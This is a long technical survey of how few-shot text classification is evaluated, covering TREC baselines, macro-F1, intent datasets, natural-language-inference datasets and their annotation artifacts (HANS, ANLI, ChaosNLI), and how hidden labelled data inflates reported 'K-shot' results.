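| Entity | 1,250 | 22.9% | 94 | 18.8% |
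| Human | 1,223 | 22.4% | 65 | 13.0% |
| Description | 1,162 | 21.3% | 138 | 27.6% |
| Numeric value | 896 | 16.4% | 113 | 22.6% |
| Location | 835 | 15.3% | 81 | 16.2% |
| Abbreviation | 86 | 1.6% | 9 | 1.8% |

The published majority baseline of 18.8% comes from always answering "entity", the largest class in the training data, which is correct for 94 of the 500 test questions. Always answering "description", the largest class in the test data, scores 27.6%. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on only capitalisation patterns and digits, and it also scored 18.8%, probably because those features carried so little information that it always answered "entity".

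The lower figure, 18.8%, is the fair baseline for a method that learns class frequencies from the training set, since it should not know the test proportions. But entity leads human by only 27 training questions, and if the order were reversed the baseline would be 13.0%. The 18.8% baseline is also too easy to beat, because a model that always answers "description" gets 27.6%. Gao and colleagues got 26.2% from an unchanged RoBERTa-large, which is above 18.8% but below the score for that constant answer. Testers should report both baselines, along with how often the model gave each answer.

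The mix of question types in the test set depends on one year's competition. The 500 test questions come from TREC 10, and 123 of them ask for a definition. In a later article, Li and Roth labelled another 500 questions from TREC 11 and gave the counts for both years together. Subtracting the TREC 10 counts leaves only three definitions and 15 description questions for TREC 11, so being good at questions like "What is a prism?" would help a model far less there. The later article's score of 92.5% for six classes comes from the combined 1,000 questions, so it is not comparable with scores on the usual 500.

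The fifty-class version is even more uneven. *Global Hierarchical Neural Networks using Hierarchical Softmax* (2023) reports between 4 and 962 training questions per class, so a tester cannot draw 16 examples from every class. Eight classes have no test questions and five have only one.

### Why accuracy and macro-F1 come apart

Accuracy counts every question equally, so a class with nine questions hardly affects it. Macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, counts every class equally. For one class, let TP be the number of its questions that the model gets right, FP the number of other questions that the model wrongly puts in the class, and FN the number of its own questions that the model puts elsewhere. Then

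F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Suppose two models each make nine mistakes on the TREC test set. Model A classifies all nine abbreviation questions as description, and model B classifies nine description questions as entity.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| F1, abbreviation | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| F1, description | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| F1, entity | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| F1, each of the other three classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
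| Macro-F1 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

For model A, the description class has 138 correct answers and nine false positives, so its F1 is 276/285, or 0.97. The F1 of zero for the abbreviation class lowers the average over the six classes to 0.83. Accuracy does not show that model A misses an entire class.

TREC is a realistic case for in-context learning because its classes differ in size. Only 86 of its 5,452 training questions are about abbreviations, so four demonstrations drawn at random include one about 6% of the time. Otherwise, the prompt gives no sign that the class exists unless it also lists the label names. Drawing K examples per class ensures that every class appears, but it also implies that the classes are equally common, which is untrue of the test set.

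Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness. If an otherwise perfect model labels one abbreviation question as description, its accuracy falls by 0.2 points and its macro-F1 by about one point. Two models that differ by a point of macro-F1 on TREC may therefore differ on a single question. It is best to report the F1 for abbreviation separately and note that it is based on nine questions. In the fifty-class version, testers also have to say how the average treats the eight classes with no test questions, since software that scores them as zero lowers every model's result.

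The test sets of AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers are balanced across classes, so accuracy and macro-F1 are usually close. Pantelidis and colleagues used macro-F1 throughout because they also tested on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions that vary widely in frequency.

### Many similar classes

Banking77 and CLINC150 are datasets for intent classification, in which a system works out what a user wants so that it can route the request. Banking77 has 77 intents, all from customers' messages to a bank. CLINC150 has 150 intents across ten areas, such as travel and cooking, plus a class for requests that fit none of the intents.

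With this many classes, even a few-shot training set can be large. Sixteen examples per class would be 1,232 labelled texts on Banking77 and 2,400 on CLINC150. The examples may not fit in the prompt either. In *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023) could fit about 110 into the prompts of the models they tested. That is enough for one example of each Banking77 class but not two, and too few for one of each CLINC150 class.

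They got around the limit by retrieving examples. For each message, a separate model picked the most similar examples from a labelled pool, usually 20, and only those went into the prompt. The prompt therefore contained only some of the labels, ideally including the right one. Their "10-shot" means ten examples per class in the pool, or 770 labelled messages on Banking77, not ten in the prompt.

Much of the accuracy in this design comes from retrieval. With the ten-per-class pool, copying the label of the single most similar example, without a language model, scored 85.4% on Banking77 and 84.8% on CLINC150. This is a much better baseline here than always predicting the most common class, which would score about 1%. The best language model, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights and a prompt of up to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), reached 92.1% on Banking77 and 98.2% on CLINC150.

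The comparison also shows that the number of classes matters less than how similar they are. The best model made far fewer mistakes on CLINC150 than on Banking77, even though CLINC150 has nearly twice as many classes. CLINC150 includes requests to book a flight and requests for a recipe, which share few words, whereas Banking77's customers all write about cards, transfers and accounts.

Longer prompts solve part of the problem. When Milios and colleagues filled a prompt of about 4,000 tokens with examples instead of showing 20, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 improved from 90.6% to 92.1% on Banking77, but the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 89.5%. Smaller models seem unable to use a long list of examples.

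The boundaries between similar intents are conventions that the label names alone do not convey. Banking77, for example, has the classes "card_arrival" and "card_delivery_estimate". Milios and colleagues show the message "What can I do if my card still hasn't arrived after 2 weeks?" with the label "card_arrival". A question about when a new card will come could belong to either class by the ordinary meaning of the words, and only labelled examples show how the dataset's makers separated them.

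The scores of models that see only the intent names are good evidence for this. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) listed all 77 intents in the prompt without examples, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.0%, about six points below the much older LLaMA 2 with its pool of 770 labelled messages. The prompts also differed in other ways, but a difference in general ability would have favoured the newer model.

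Li and Wagle also trained two small models on intent-classification data. On Banking77, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 69.0% to 76.7% and Qwen3-0.6B rose from 22.2% to 64.0%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by four points for the larger model and slightly for the smaller one. Since the training had not improved the models' general knowledge, they probably learned things specific to the task, including where the boundaries between intents lie.

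This makes intent datasets more useful than AG News or DBpedia for testing whether a model can learn from examples. On HWU64, a similar dataset with 64 intents, Milios and colleagues replaced the class names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Every model did worse but still improved with more examples at about the same rate.

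## Choosing an inference dataset

A model can often classify a news item or a question from a few keywords. Natural-language inference should be harder to do this way, because the label depends on how a premise and a hypothesis relate, not on either sentence alone. This makes inference, in principle, the best task in the usual few-shot suite for testing whether a model understands what it reads. How well a particular dataset tests this depends largely on who wrote its sentences and how.

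*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI. Its instructions to workers illustrate the three labels with one premise, "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise leaves both open |
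| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs can't run and sit at the same time |

In these datasets, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge would infer from the premise that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes this standard from an early textual-entailment challenge. It is looser than entailment in formal logic, which requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible situation where the premise is true.

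Contradiction labels also depend on a convention about whether two sentences describe the same event. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. SNLI largely avoids this problem because both sentences in a pair are meant to describe one photograph. A model that treats them as separate scenes will label contradictory pairs neutral and lose points on SNLI, even though that reading is defensible.

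### Where the pairs come from

SNLI's premises are captions that people wrote for photographs on Flickr. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk read these captions without seeing the photographs. For each one, they wrote a new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced about 570,000 pairs, spread almost evenly over the three labels.

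For a tenth of SNLI's pairs, including the whole development and test sets, four more workers each chose a label. The gold label, which counts as correct, is the one that at least three of the five people chose. About 2% of these pairs have no gold label. Testers leave them out, so few-shot papers report scores on 9,842 of the development set's 10,000 pairs.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MNLI with almost the same procedure as SNLI. Their premises come from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. The training data and the "matched" test items come from five of these, and the "mismatched" test items come from the other five, so a paper should state which test set it used. MNLI is harder for models than SNLI, although people agree on the labels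 about equally often. The same neural network, trained separately on each dataset, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MNLI.

RTE combines pairs from several of the annual textual-entailment challenges. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, most pairs in the second challenge came from the output of search systems run on news text, and researchers labelled them. One premise mentions a campaign in San Francisco by "Mayor Gavin Newsom", and its hypothesis, labelled entailment, is that Newsom is a politician of San Francisco. RTE pairs therefore look more like what an information system handles, but the dataset is small, so scores are imprecise.

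CommitmentBank, which few-shot papers often call CB, began as a linguistic study of when speakers commit themselves to something they mention without asserting it (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019). De Marneffe and colleagues collected 1,200 passages from real texts, each ending in a sentence that embeds a clause under a question, a negation, a conditional or a word such as "might". Given the invented example "Did Anna know that the shop had closed?", most readers would conclude that the shop had closed, but they would not if "know" were replaced with "think".

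In the inference version of CommitmentBank, which SuperGLUE includes, the passage is the premise and the embedded clause is the hypothesis. The label comes from readers' average rating of how committed the speaker is to the truth of the clause. Nobody wrote these hypotheses to match a label, so they should contain fewer accidental clues to the label than hypotheses written by crowdworkers. A model could still do well by knowing how verbs such as "know" and "think" usually behave, but that is part of what the dataset is meant to test.

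### Two labels or three

SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank have three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. RTE merges neutral and contradiction into "not entailment", which makes the task easier. A good RTE score is therefore no evidence that a model can tell a hypothesis the premise contradicts from one that might be true. For example, a model that recognises every entailment but can only guess between neutral and contradiction would score about 67% on a balanced test with three labels, and 100% on the same test with two.

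Merging the labels of a three-way set also changes the baseline, so a tester has to recompute it. Always giving the most frequent answer scores about 34% on SNLI with three labels, but Bowman and colleagues note that it scores 66% after merging. RTE avoids this problem because its two classes are similar in size.

### Clues in the hypothesis

Writing three hypotheses for caption after caption is tedious, and workers found shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, inferred several of these shortcuts from the finished texts. To write a true sentence, workers often made the premise vaguer, changing "dog" to "animal" or an exact number to "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason, a purpose or an adjective. For a false one, they used a negation or said that someone was sleeping, which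 rules out almost any activity. "Cat" is common in SNLI's contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since the example with the two dogs includes "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose, "to catch a stick".

Hypothesis length is another clue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Specific wording can be a stronger clue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, a 2025 paper, found that every pair containing "nobody is" was labeled contradiction. But most strong clues are rare, so a classifier has to combine many of them.

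Researchers measure how much these clues reveal about the label by training a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. Gururangan and colleagues used words and word pairs as features. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network, and *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with RoBERTa.

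| Classifier | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent class | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Words and word pairs (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa (Nie and colleagues) | 71.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

On SNLI, a classifier that never sees the premise scores about twice as high as chance. The best few-shot score that Gao and colleagues reported for RoBERTa-large, 79.7% with 16 examples per class, is only eight points above what RoBERTa scores without the premise.

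The comparison is somewhat unfair to few-shot models, because the premise-free classifiers learned the clues from hundreds of thousands of hypotheses, and 48 are too few to learn them from. A few-shot model can exploit the clues only if it already associates them with labels, such as negation with contradiction, or if the dataset was in its training data. Running the same few-shot prompt without the premises tests this directly. If the score stays well above the majority baseline, the model is getting some of its answers from the hypotheses alone.

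Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also beat the majority baseline on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares patterns that SNLI's human-written hypotheses lack.

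Training a model to rely less on clues in the hypothesis helps only a little. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gave less weight to SNLI examples that a premise-free model found easy. The trained model's measured agreement with the premise-free model's biases fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets into "easy" items, which their premise-free classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's matched items, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. So the clues had inflated the model's overall scores. It was still using the premise, though, because a model that relied only on the same clues would get every hard item wrong. Nie and colleagues later found that RoBERTa reached 84.7% on the hard SNLI items.

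### Word overlap and HANS

A model that uses both sentences can still take a shortcut, such as answering entailment whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for detecting three versions of this shortcut. Its 30,000 pairs come from sentence templates filled with a small vocabulary. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The last two columns show the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, after training on MNLI.

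| Shortcut | The premise supposedly entails | Pair on which it fails | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

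The same model scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it almost always answered entailment and averaged about 55%, barely above the 50% it would have scored by giving that answer every time. HANS results should therefore always include a separate score for the pairs where the shortcut fails.

MNLI's training data has few examples that would teach a model not to rely on lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical-overlap rule and only 261 that break it. Half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly with another crude rule.

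BERT learned to avoid the shortcut when its training data included counterexamples. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, it got nearly everything on HANS right, with no loss on MNLI. When they left some templates out of training, BERT handled several of them well but got none of the entailed passive pairs right, such as the one where "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". It had probably learned from the other passive pairs that passives are never entailed. Few-shot demonstrations should therefore come from MNLI, with HANS kept for testing, since a model may copy HANS's templates.

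People also make mistakes on HANS. Mechanical Turk workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. The workers did equally well on the half where the shortcut gives the right answer and the half where it gives the wrong one, so their mistakes don't seem to come from the shortcut.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were hard to separate in its pairs. Testers who prompt a model for three labels can either convert its most probable label or add the neutral and contradiction probabilities before comparing them with entailment. If the probabilities are 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction, the first method gives entailment and the second gives non-entailment. The choice made little difference to McCoy and colleagues because their trained models usually put more than half of the probability on one label. A few-shot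 model may spread its probability more evenly, so testers should report which method they used.

A model can score well on MNLI and still rely on the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT on MNLI and measured 84.6% on that dataset, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. Its best remedy, which searches for shortcuts in the data and trains against them, raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, with a spread of 19 points across three training runs.

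RoBERTa, a stronger model, had a related weakness. After training on SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset, it scored 90.6% on MNLI's matched items. Nie and colleagues measured 67.9% on a version that adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which lowers its word overlap with the premise without changing the answer.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 1B on HANS with a few-shot prompt, and the model scored 52.3%. Strengthening some of its internal components that track sentence structure raised the score only to 54.9%. Gemma 3 1B is very small, so the result shows little about the strongest models.

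*Metaphor and Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, tested the much larger Qwen2.5-72B on inference with figurative language. The model did best on the datasets whose premises and hypotheses shared the most words. In one dataset, it scored 95.4% on metaphorical pairs with very similar wording and 88.6% on literal pairs that differed more. This is only a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may be easier for other reasons.

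### Hypotheses written to fool a model

Nie and colleagues tried to remove easy clues from their dataset, ANLI, while collecting it. A worker saw a short passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis. A model then predicted the label, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the prediction was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, other workers checked whether the target label fitted. The test sets contain only pairs that passed this check.

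ANLI has three rounds of data, each collected against a stronger model. The first round used BERT and the other two used groups of RoBERTa models. The test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 pairs, split equally among three classes, so chance accuracy is 33%. The table gives RoBERTa's 2019 scores.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | Both sentences | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
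| These, a fact-checking dataset and ANLI | Both sentences | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| These, a fact-checking dataset and ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

A model trained on SNLI and MNLI without premises scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI, so the clues it learned from those datasets don't help there. But ANLI has clues of its own, as the bottom row shows. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa with the premise was hardly better than RoBERTa without it. Nie and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the test sets, and showed that a model can learn to do well on MNLI from ANLI's training data.

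ANLI scores also depend on which model was the opponent. BERT, the first-round opponent, scored exactly zero on that round when trained on the same data as before, because the test set contains only examples it got wrong. After training on all the data, RoBERTa, the third-round opponent, did worse on that round than XLNet, a comparable model, which scored 48.3%. The workers had found weaknesses particular to RoBERTa, so a low ANLI score for a related model may understate its inference ability.

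ANLI's passages are much longer than SNLI's captions, and more than half of its pairs need outside knowledge or reasoning about facts. A model can therefore fail because it lacks a fact, even if it understands both texts.

### When people disagree about the label

All of these scores rely on the assumption that each pair has one correct label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by asking 50 people to rate each of about 500 pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". For most pairs, a single peak described the ratings well enough, as it would if people disagreed only through carelessness. For many others, two or more peaks predicted held-out ratings better, so different groups of readers were consistently drawing different conclusions. Collecting more ratings and adding context did not remove the disagreement.

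Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 development pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. In their dataset, ChaosNLI, the new majority label differs from the original gold label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

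In two of their examples, most of the new readers disagreed with the gold label about whether the pair was neutral. One caption describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five people chose entailment, so that became the gold label, but 93 of the 100 new readers chose neutral. In an MNLI pair, someone sees a man's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that the man was preparing to fire. The gold label was neutral, but 94 of the new readers chose entailment.

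Neutral is the least reliable label because it depends on where a reader draws the line between "probably" and "possibly". In SNLI, agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The label also covers two kinds of pair. In the first, everyone may agree that the premise leaves the question open, as when a woman on a beach may or may not have brown hair. In the second, readers may split between entailment and neutral, as they did 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a parachute was "falling to safety". If a model answers entailment, it is wrong on the first kind but defensible on the second.

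Some disagreement comes from mistakes, though. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, used dissenting SNLI labels to imitate realistic mistakes, which is reasonable where one worker misread a sentence. The individual labels don't show which dissenters were careless, so a tester can't assume that every minority answer is an error or that every one is a valid reading.

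Disagreement over labels limits the highest meaningful score. The changed labels make up 3.8% of SNLI's development set and 5.1% of MNLI's matched set, so even if every other label is right, a model that always gave the answer most people prefer would score at most about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MNLI. Within ChaosNLI, the best models in 2020 got about 90% of the pairs with the most agreement right, but only about 50% of those with the least. When Nie, Zhou and Bansal asked another 100 people about a sample of the MNLI pairs, the majority answer matched the old gold label only 66% of the time. RoBERTa-large scored 67% on the whole set of such pairs, so better language understanding could have raised its score there only a little.

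### Using an inference score as evidence of understanding

The argument for inference datasets is that solving them completely requires nearly everything involved in reading, including word meaning, grammar, negation and everyday knowledge. But a model can score well without most of these abilities. Running one control at a time can't rule this out, because a model could use clues in the hypothesis on some items and word overlap on others.

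Suppose that a classifier that never sees the premise gets 54 of 100 MNLI pairs right, and an overlap rule gets 20 of the others. A system that always picked the right shortcut could then score 74% without understanding how the sentences relate. A model that scores 88% must have got at least 14 of the remaining 26 pairs right. Neither shortcut gets any of those pairs right, so the score would be evidence that the model compares meanings.

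Testers should therefore report accuracy separately on the pairs where both controls fail. Overlap rules are easy to build. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, used one that predicts entailment for the pairs with the most shared words, contradiction for the middle group and neutral for those with the fewest. The rule scored 57.0 F1 on the raw data and 39.7 on a filtered hard subset, so careful selection can weaken this shortcut.

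The remaining pairs are not a perfect test either. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing easy items creates new patterns. For example, once the contradictions containing "no" are gone, "no" becomes a clue to the other labels. Some easy items also require real inference, such as from "dog" to "animal", so a model that gets them right may have reasoned properly. The items that both controls get wrong probably also have more doubtful labels. MNLI's release includes all five individual labels for each development pair, so a tester can check how the model does on the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed.

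## Drawing the labelled examples and fixing the settings

Every dataset described so far has hundreds or thousands of training labels. A few-shot test should use only a few of them, but it is easy to use more without counting them. A tester who compares several prompts on labelled data, or searches a training set for good demonstrations, uses labels that the reported K doesn't include.

A clean test goes like this:

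1. Choose K and state whether it counts examples per class or in total.
2. Draw the examples at random from the training split and record the random seed, so that others can repeat the draw.
3. Choose every setting using only those examples. This covers the template, the label words, the order of the demonstrations and, in fine-tuning, things like the learning rate and the number of training steps.
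4. Keep the same examples for the whole test set, and score it once.
5. Repeat with new draws, at least five times, because a lucky draw can shift the score a lot. When comparing methods, give them all the same draws.

### Equal numbers per class or a random draw

Most few-shot papers draw the same number of examples from each class. A model can learn from a balanced set how many classes there are, what each looks like and that none seems more common than the others. Someone starting with unsorted texts wouldn't have this information.

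The difference is small on AG News, where the classes are equally common, but large on TREC. Drawing 16 examples per class from TREC requires 16 questions about abbreviations, which make up only 1.6% of the training questions. A person labelling in random order would have to label about 1,000 questions to find them. Searching for phrases like "stand for" would be quicker, but the examples would all look alike.

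A random draw requires labels only for the examples it contains, and its class proportions roughly reflect the real ones. However, it can miss rare classes. Fifty random TREC questions include no abbreviation question about 45% of the time. A balanced draw makes sense for testing whether a model can learn the classes at all, while a random draw is better for estimating the results a user with a small labelling budget would get.

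### Sixteen per class, or 32

Later work has copied the protocol that Gao and colleagues used for their method, LM-BFF. For each dataset, they drew 16 training examples per class and a development set of the same size for choosing settings. They tried three learning rates and three batch sizes, trained each combination for 1,000 steps and checked it on the development set every 100 steps. This gave 90 candidate models per draw, and they kept the best one. They repeated this for five draws and averaged the test scores.

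A development set this small gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. On SST-2 it has 32 sentences, so each one is worth 3.1 percentage points, and a model that is right 90% of the time could easily score anywhere between 80% and 100%. With 90 candidates, which one scores highest depends partly on luck.

Gao and colleagues also ran their method without a development set, using settings from earlier work, and with a development set ten times the size of the training set. The training examples numbered 16 per class in every case. These are the results for prompt-based fine-tuning:

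| Development set | Labels used per training example | SST-2 | SNLI | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 92.1% | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| Same size as the training set | 2 | 92.7% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Ten times the training set | 11 | 93.0% | 79.7% | 89.3% |

On TREC, better-chosen settings alone added 4.5 points, a larger gain than many papers report for a new method. Gao and colleagues don't report the spread for this comparison, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain, but the largest development set gave the best score in all eight of their comparisons.

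Gao and colleagues also used some labels that they didn't count. They picked the range of learning rates and batch sizes in pilot experiments on SST-2 and SNLI, and they claim to be close to a true few-shot setting only for the other datasets. LM-BFF also adds demonstrations similar to each input, chosen from the 16 examples per class by a model that had been trained on SNLI and MNLI. When Gao and colleagues replaced that model with a plain RoBERTa, the SNLI score fell only from 79.7% to 79.5%.

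Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, object to calling this protocol K-shot because it uses K labelled examples per class for training and another K for development. A "16-shot" result therefore uses 64 labels on SST-2, which has two classes, and 192 on TREC, which has six.

Logan and colleagues made better use of the same number of labelled examples, 2K per class. They chose settings by fourfold cross-validation, training on three quarters of the examples, scoring on the remaining quarter and rotating until every quarter had been used for scoring, so every label helped to choose the settings. They then trained on one half of the examples, used the other half to decide when to stop, and repeated the whole procedure for ten draws.

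They also found that templates taken from earlier papers did best on average, and the ones they wrote themselves by intuition did noticeably worse. The earlier papers don't explain where their templates came from, so someone may have tuned them on a large labelled set. A tester who copies a published template may be benefiting from thousands of labels without knowing it.

### What happens without the extra labels

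In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much earlier results depended on held-out labels. They call a method "tuned" if it learns from a few examples but uses a large held-out set to choose its settings, and "true" few-shot learning if it has only the few examples. By this definition, much of the best-known work was tuned. Brown and colleagues, for example, used validation accuracy to compare prompts with different wordings and numbers of demonstrations.

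The same thing had happened in zero-shot testing. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, was known for classifying images without training examples. Perez and colleagues noticed in its public code that its developers had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers reported a 5% gain from tuning prompts.

To see how well a tester could choose without a held-out set, Perez and colleagues tried two criteria. Suppose there are five labelled examples and several candidate prompts. Leave-one-out cross-validation shows the model four of the examples, asks for the label of the fifth, and repeats this for each example in turn. The score of a prompt is the average loss on the correct labels:

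CV = −(1/5) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other four examples)

The second criterion, minimum description length, has the model predict each label from only the examples before it:

MDL = −(1/5) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, examples 1 to i − 1)

Minimum description length needs one run of the model, while cross-validation needs five. Its name comes from the idea that a good method compresses the labels well. Under both criteria, the prompt with the lowest value is chosen. Using probabilities instead of accuracy avoids ties, since accuracy on five examples can take only six values.

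Neither criterion worked well. Perez and colleagues first tested nine language models on recalling facts, such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. For most model sizes, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat a random one only about 56% of the time. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen prompt was sometimes far worse than average. Raising the number of examples to 40 did not clearly help the smaller models. The results on RTE and CommitmentBank were similar.

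The fine-tuning test used ADAPET, the top few-shot method on SuperGLUE at the time. Its designers had used validation examples to decide when to stop training and how many words to mask. Perez and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four options for each setting, training on 32 examples from each of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. They repeated this with four different training sets.

| How the setting was chosen | Average over eight tasks |
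|---|---|
| Best of 16 on the validation set | 77.2 |
| Average of all 16, as if chosen at random | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst of 16 on the validation set | 69.4 |

On individual tasks, choosing the settings with only the 32 examples gave scores about 2 to 10% lower than the best setting did. On RTE, for example, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 68.7% with cross-validation. The averages of 73.0 and 73.4 are below the published scores of PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), two earlier methods that ADAPET had seemed to improve on.

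The real loss is probably somewhat smaller than this. Perez and colleagues chose the best setting on the same validation items they used to score it, so part of the 77.2 is luck. The comparison with PET and iPET may also be unfair to ADAPET, because they doubt that anyone designed those methods without looking at validation scores. Neither point affects the more worrying result, which is that the two criteria did no better than picking a setting at random. A preliminary analysis suggested that doing better would take several thousand examples.

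A few labels can still help rule out bad choices. Logan and colleagues compared orderings of the premise, the hypothesis and the blank on MNLI, where the order makes a large difference. Accuracy on their tiny development set explained 79% of the variation in test accuracy. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, mostly compared sensible prompts and settings that differed by a few points, too little to detect with a handful of examples.

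A tester can use the drawn examples to throw out templates that clearly fail. If several remain, reporting their average score is more honest than reporting the best. Perez and colleagues also recommend listing every prompt tried, counting validation examples in K, and reporting how many times the method ran on the test set, which should ideally be once. They advise against reusing settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark.

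### Retrieving demonstrations from the training set

Many papers from 2026 use more labelled examples than each prompt contains, because their methods retrieve the prompt's few demonstrations from a large labelled pool, often the dataset's whole training split.

Song and colleagues, for example, describe their tests on AG News as four-shot. For each test article, a similarity model finds the 20 closest articles in the training set, and a small trained network picks four of them using both their texts and their labels. Song and colleagues don't state the size of the AG News pool, but the standard training split has 120,000 labelled articles. They tested their main models on up to 2,000 articles. The number of labels behind the result depends on what one counts:

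| What to count | Labels on AG News |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in one prompt | 4 |
| Demonstrations over 2,000 test articles | up to 8,000 |
| Candidates that the network compared | up to 40,000 |
| The whole pool, if it is the standard training split | 120,000 |

The middle two figures are upper limits, because the same training article can be a neighbour of several test articles. Song and colleagues also used up to 2,000 training texts to train the network. A larger model rated 32 candidate demonstrations for each text, using the candidates' labels but not the text's own label, so this step adds little to the count.

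Calling this four-shot is misleading even on the narrower counts. A user with no labels who wanted to classify 2,000 articles this way might have to label 8,000 others first, when labelling the 2,000 by hand would be less work.

Perez and colleagues argue that a method should be compared with ordinary supervised training on the same total number of labels. The best AG News score that Song and colleagues report is 93.4%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 500 articles. This only matches the decade-old neural network trained on the full training split. A language model with retrieval is convenient because it needs no training of its own, but on this dataset there is no sign that it uses the labels more effectively than supervised training does.

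Wang and colleagues draw demonstrations at random, one per class, but train a selector to predict which draws will work. For each text in a training set, they run the language model with 20 random sets of demonstrations and check each answer against the text's label. They train the selector on these results and use a validation set to decide how strict it should be. They don't state how many training texts they used, though Song and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 per dataset when they reran the method.

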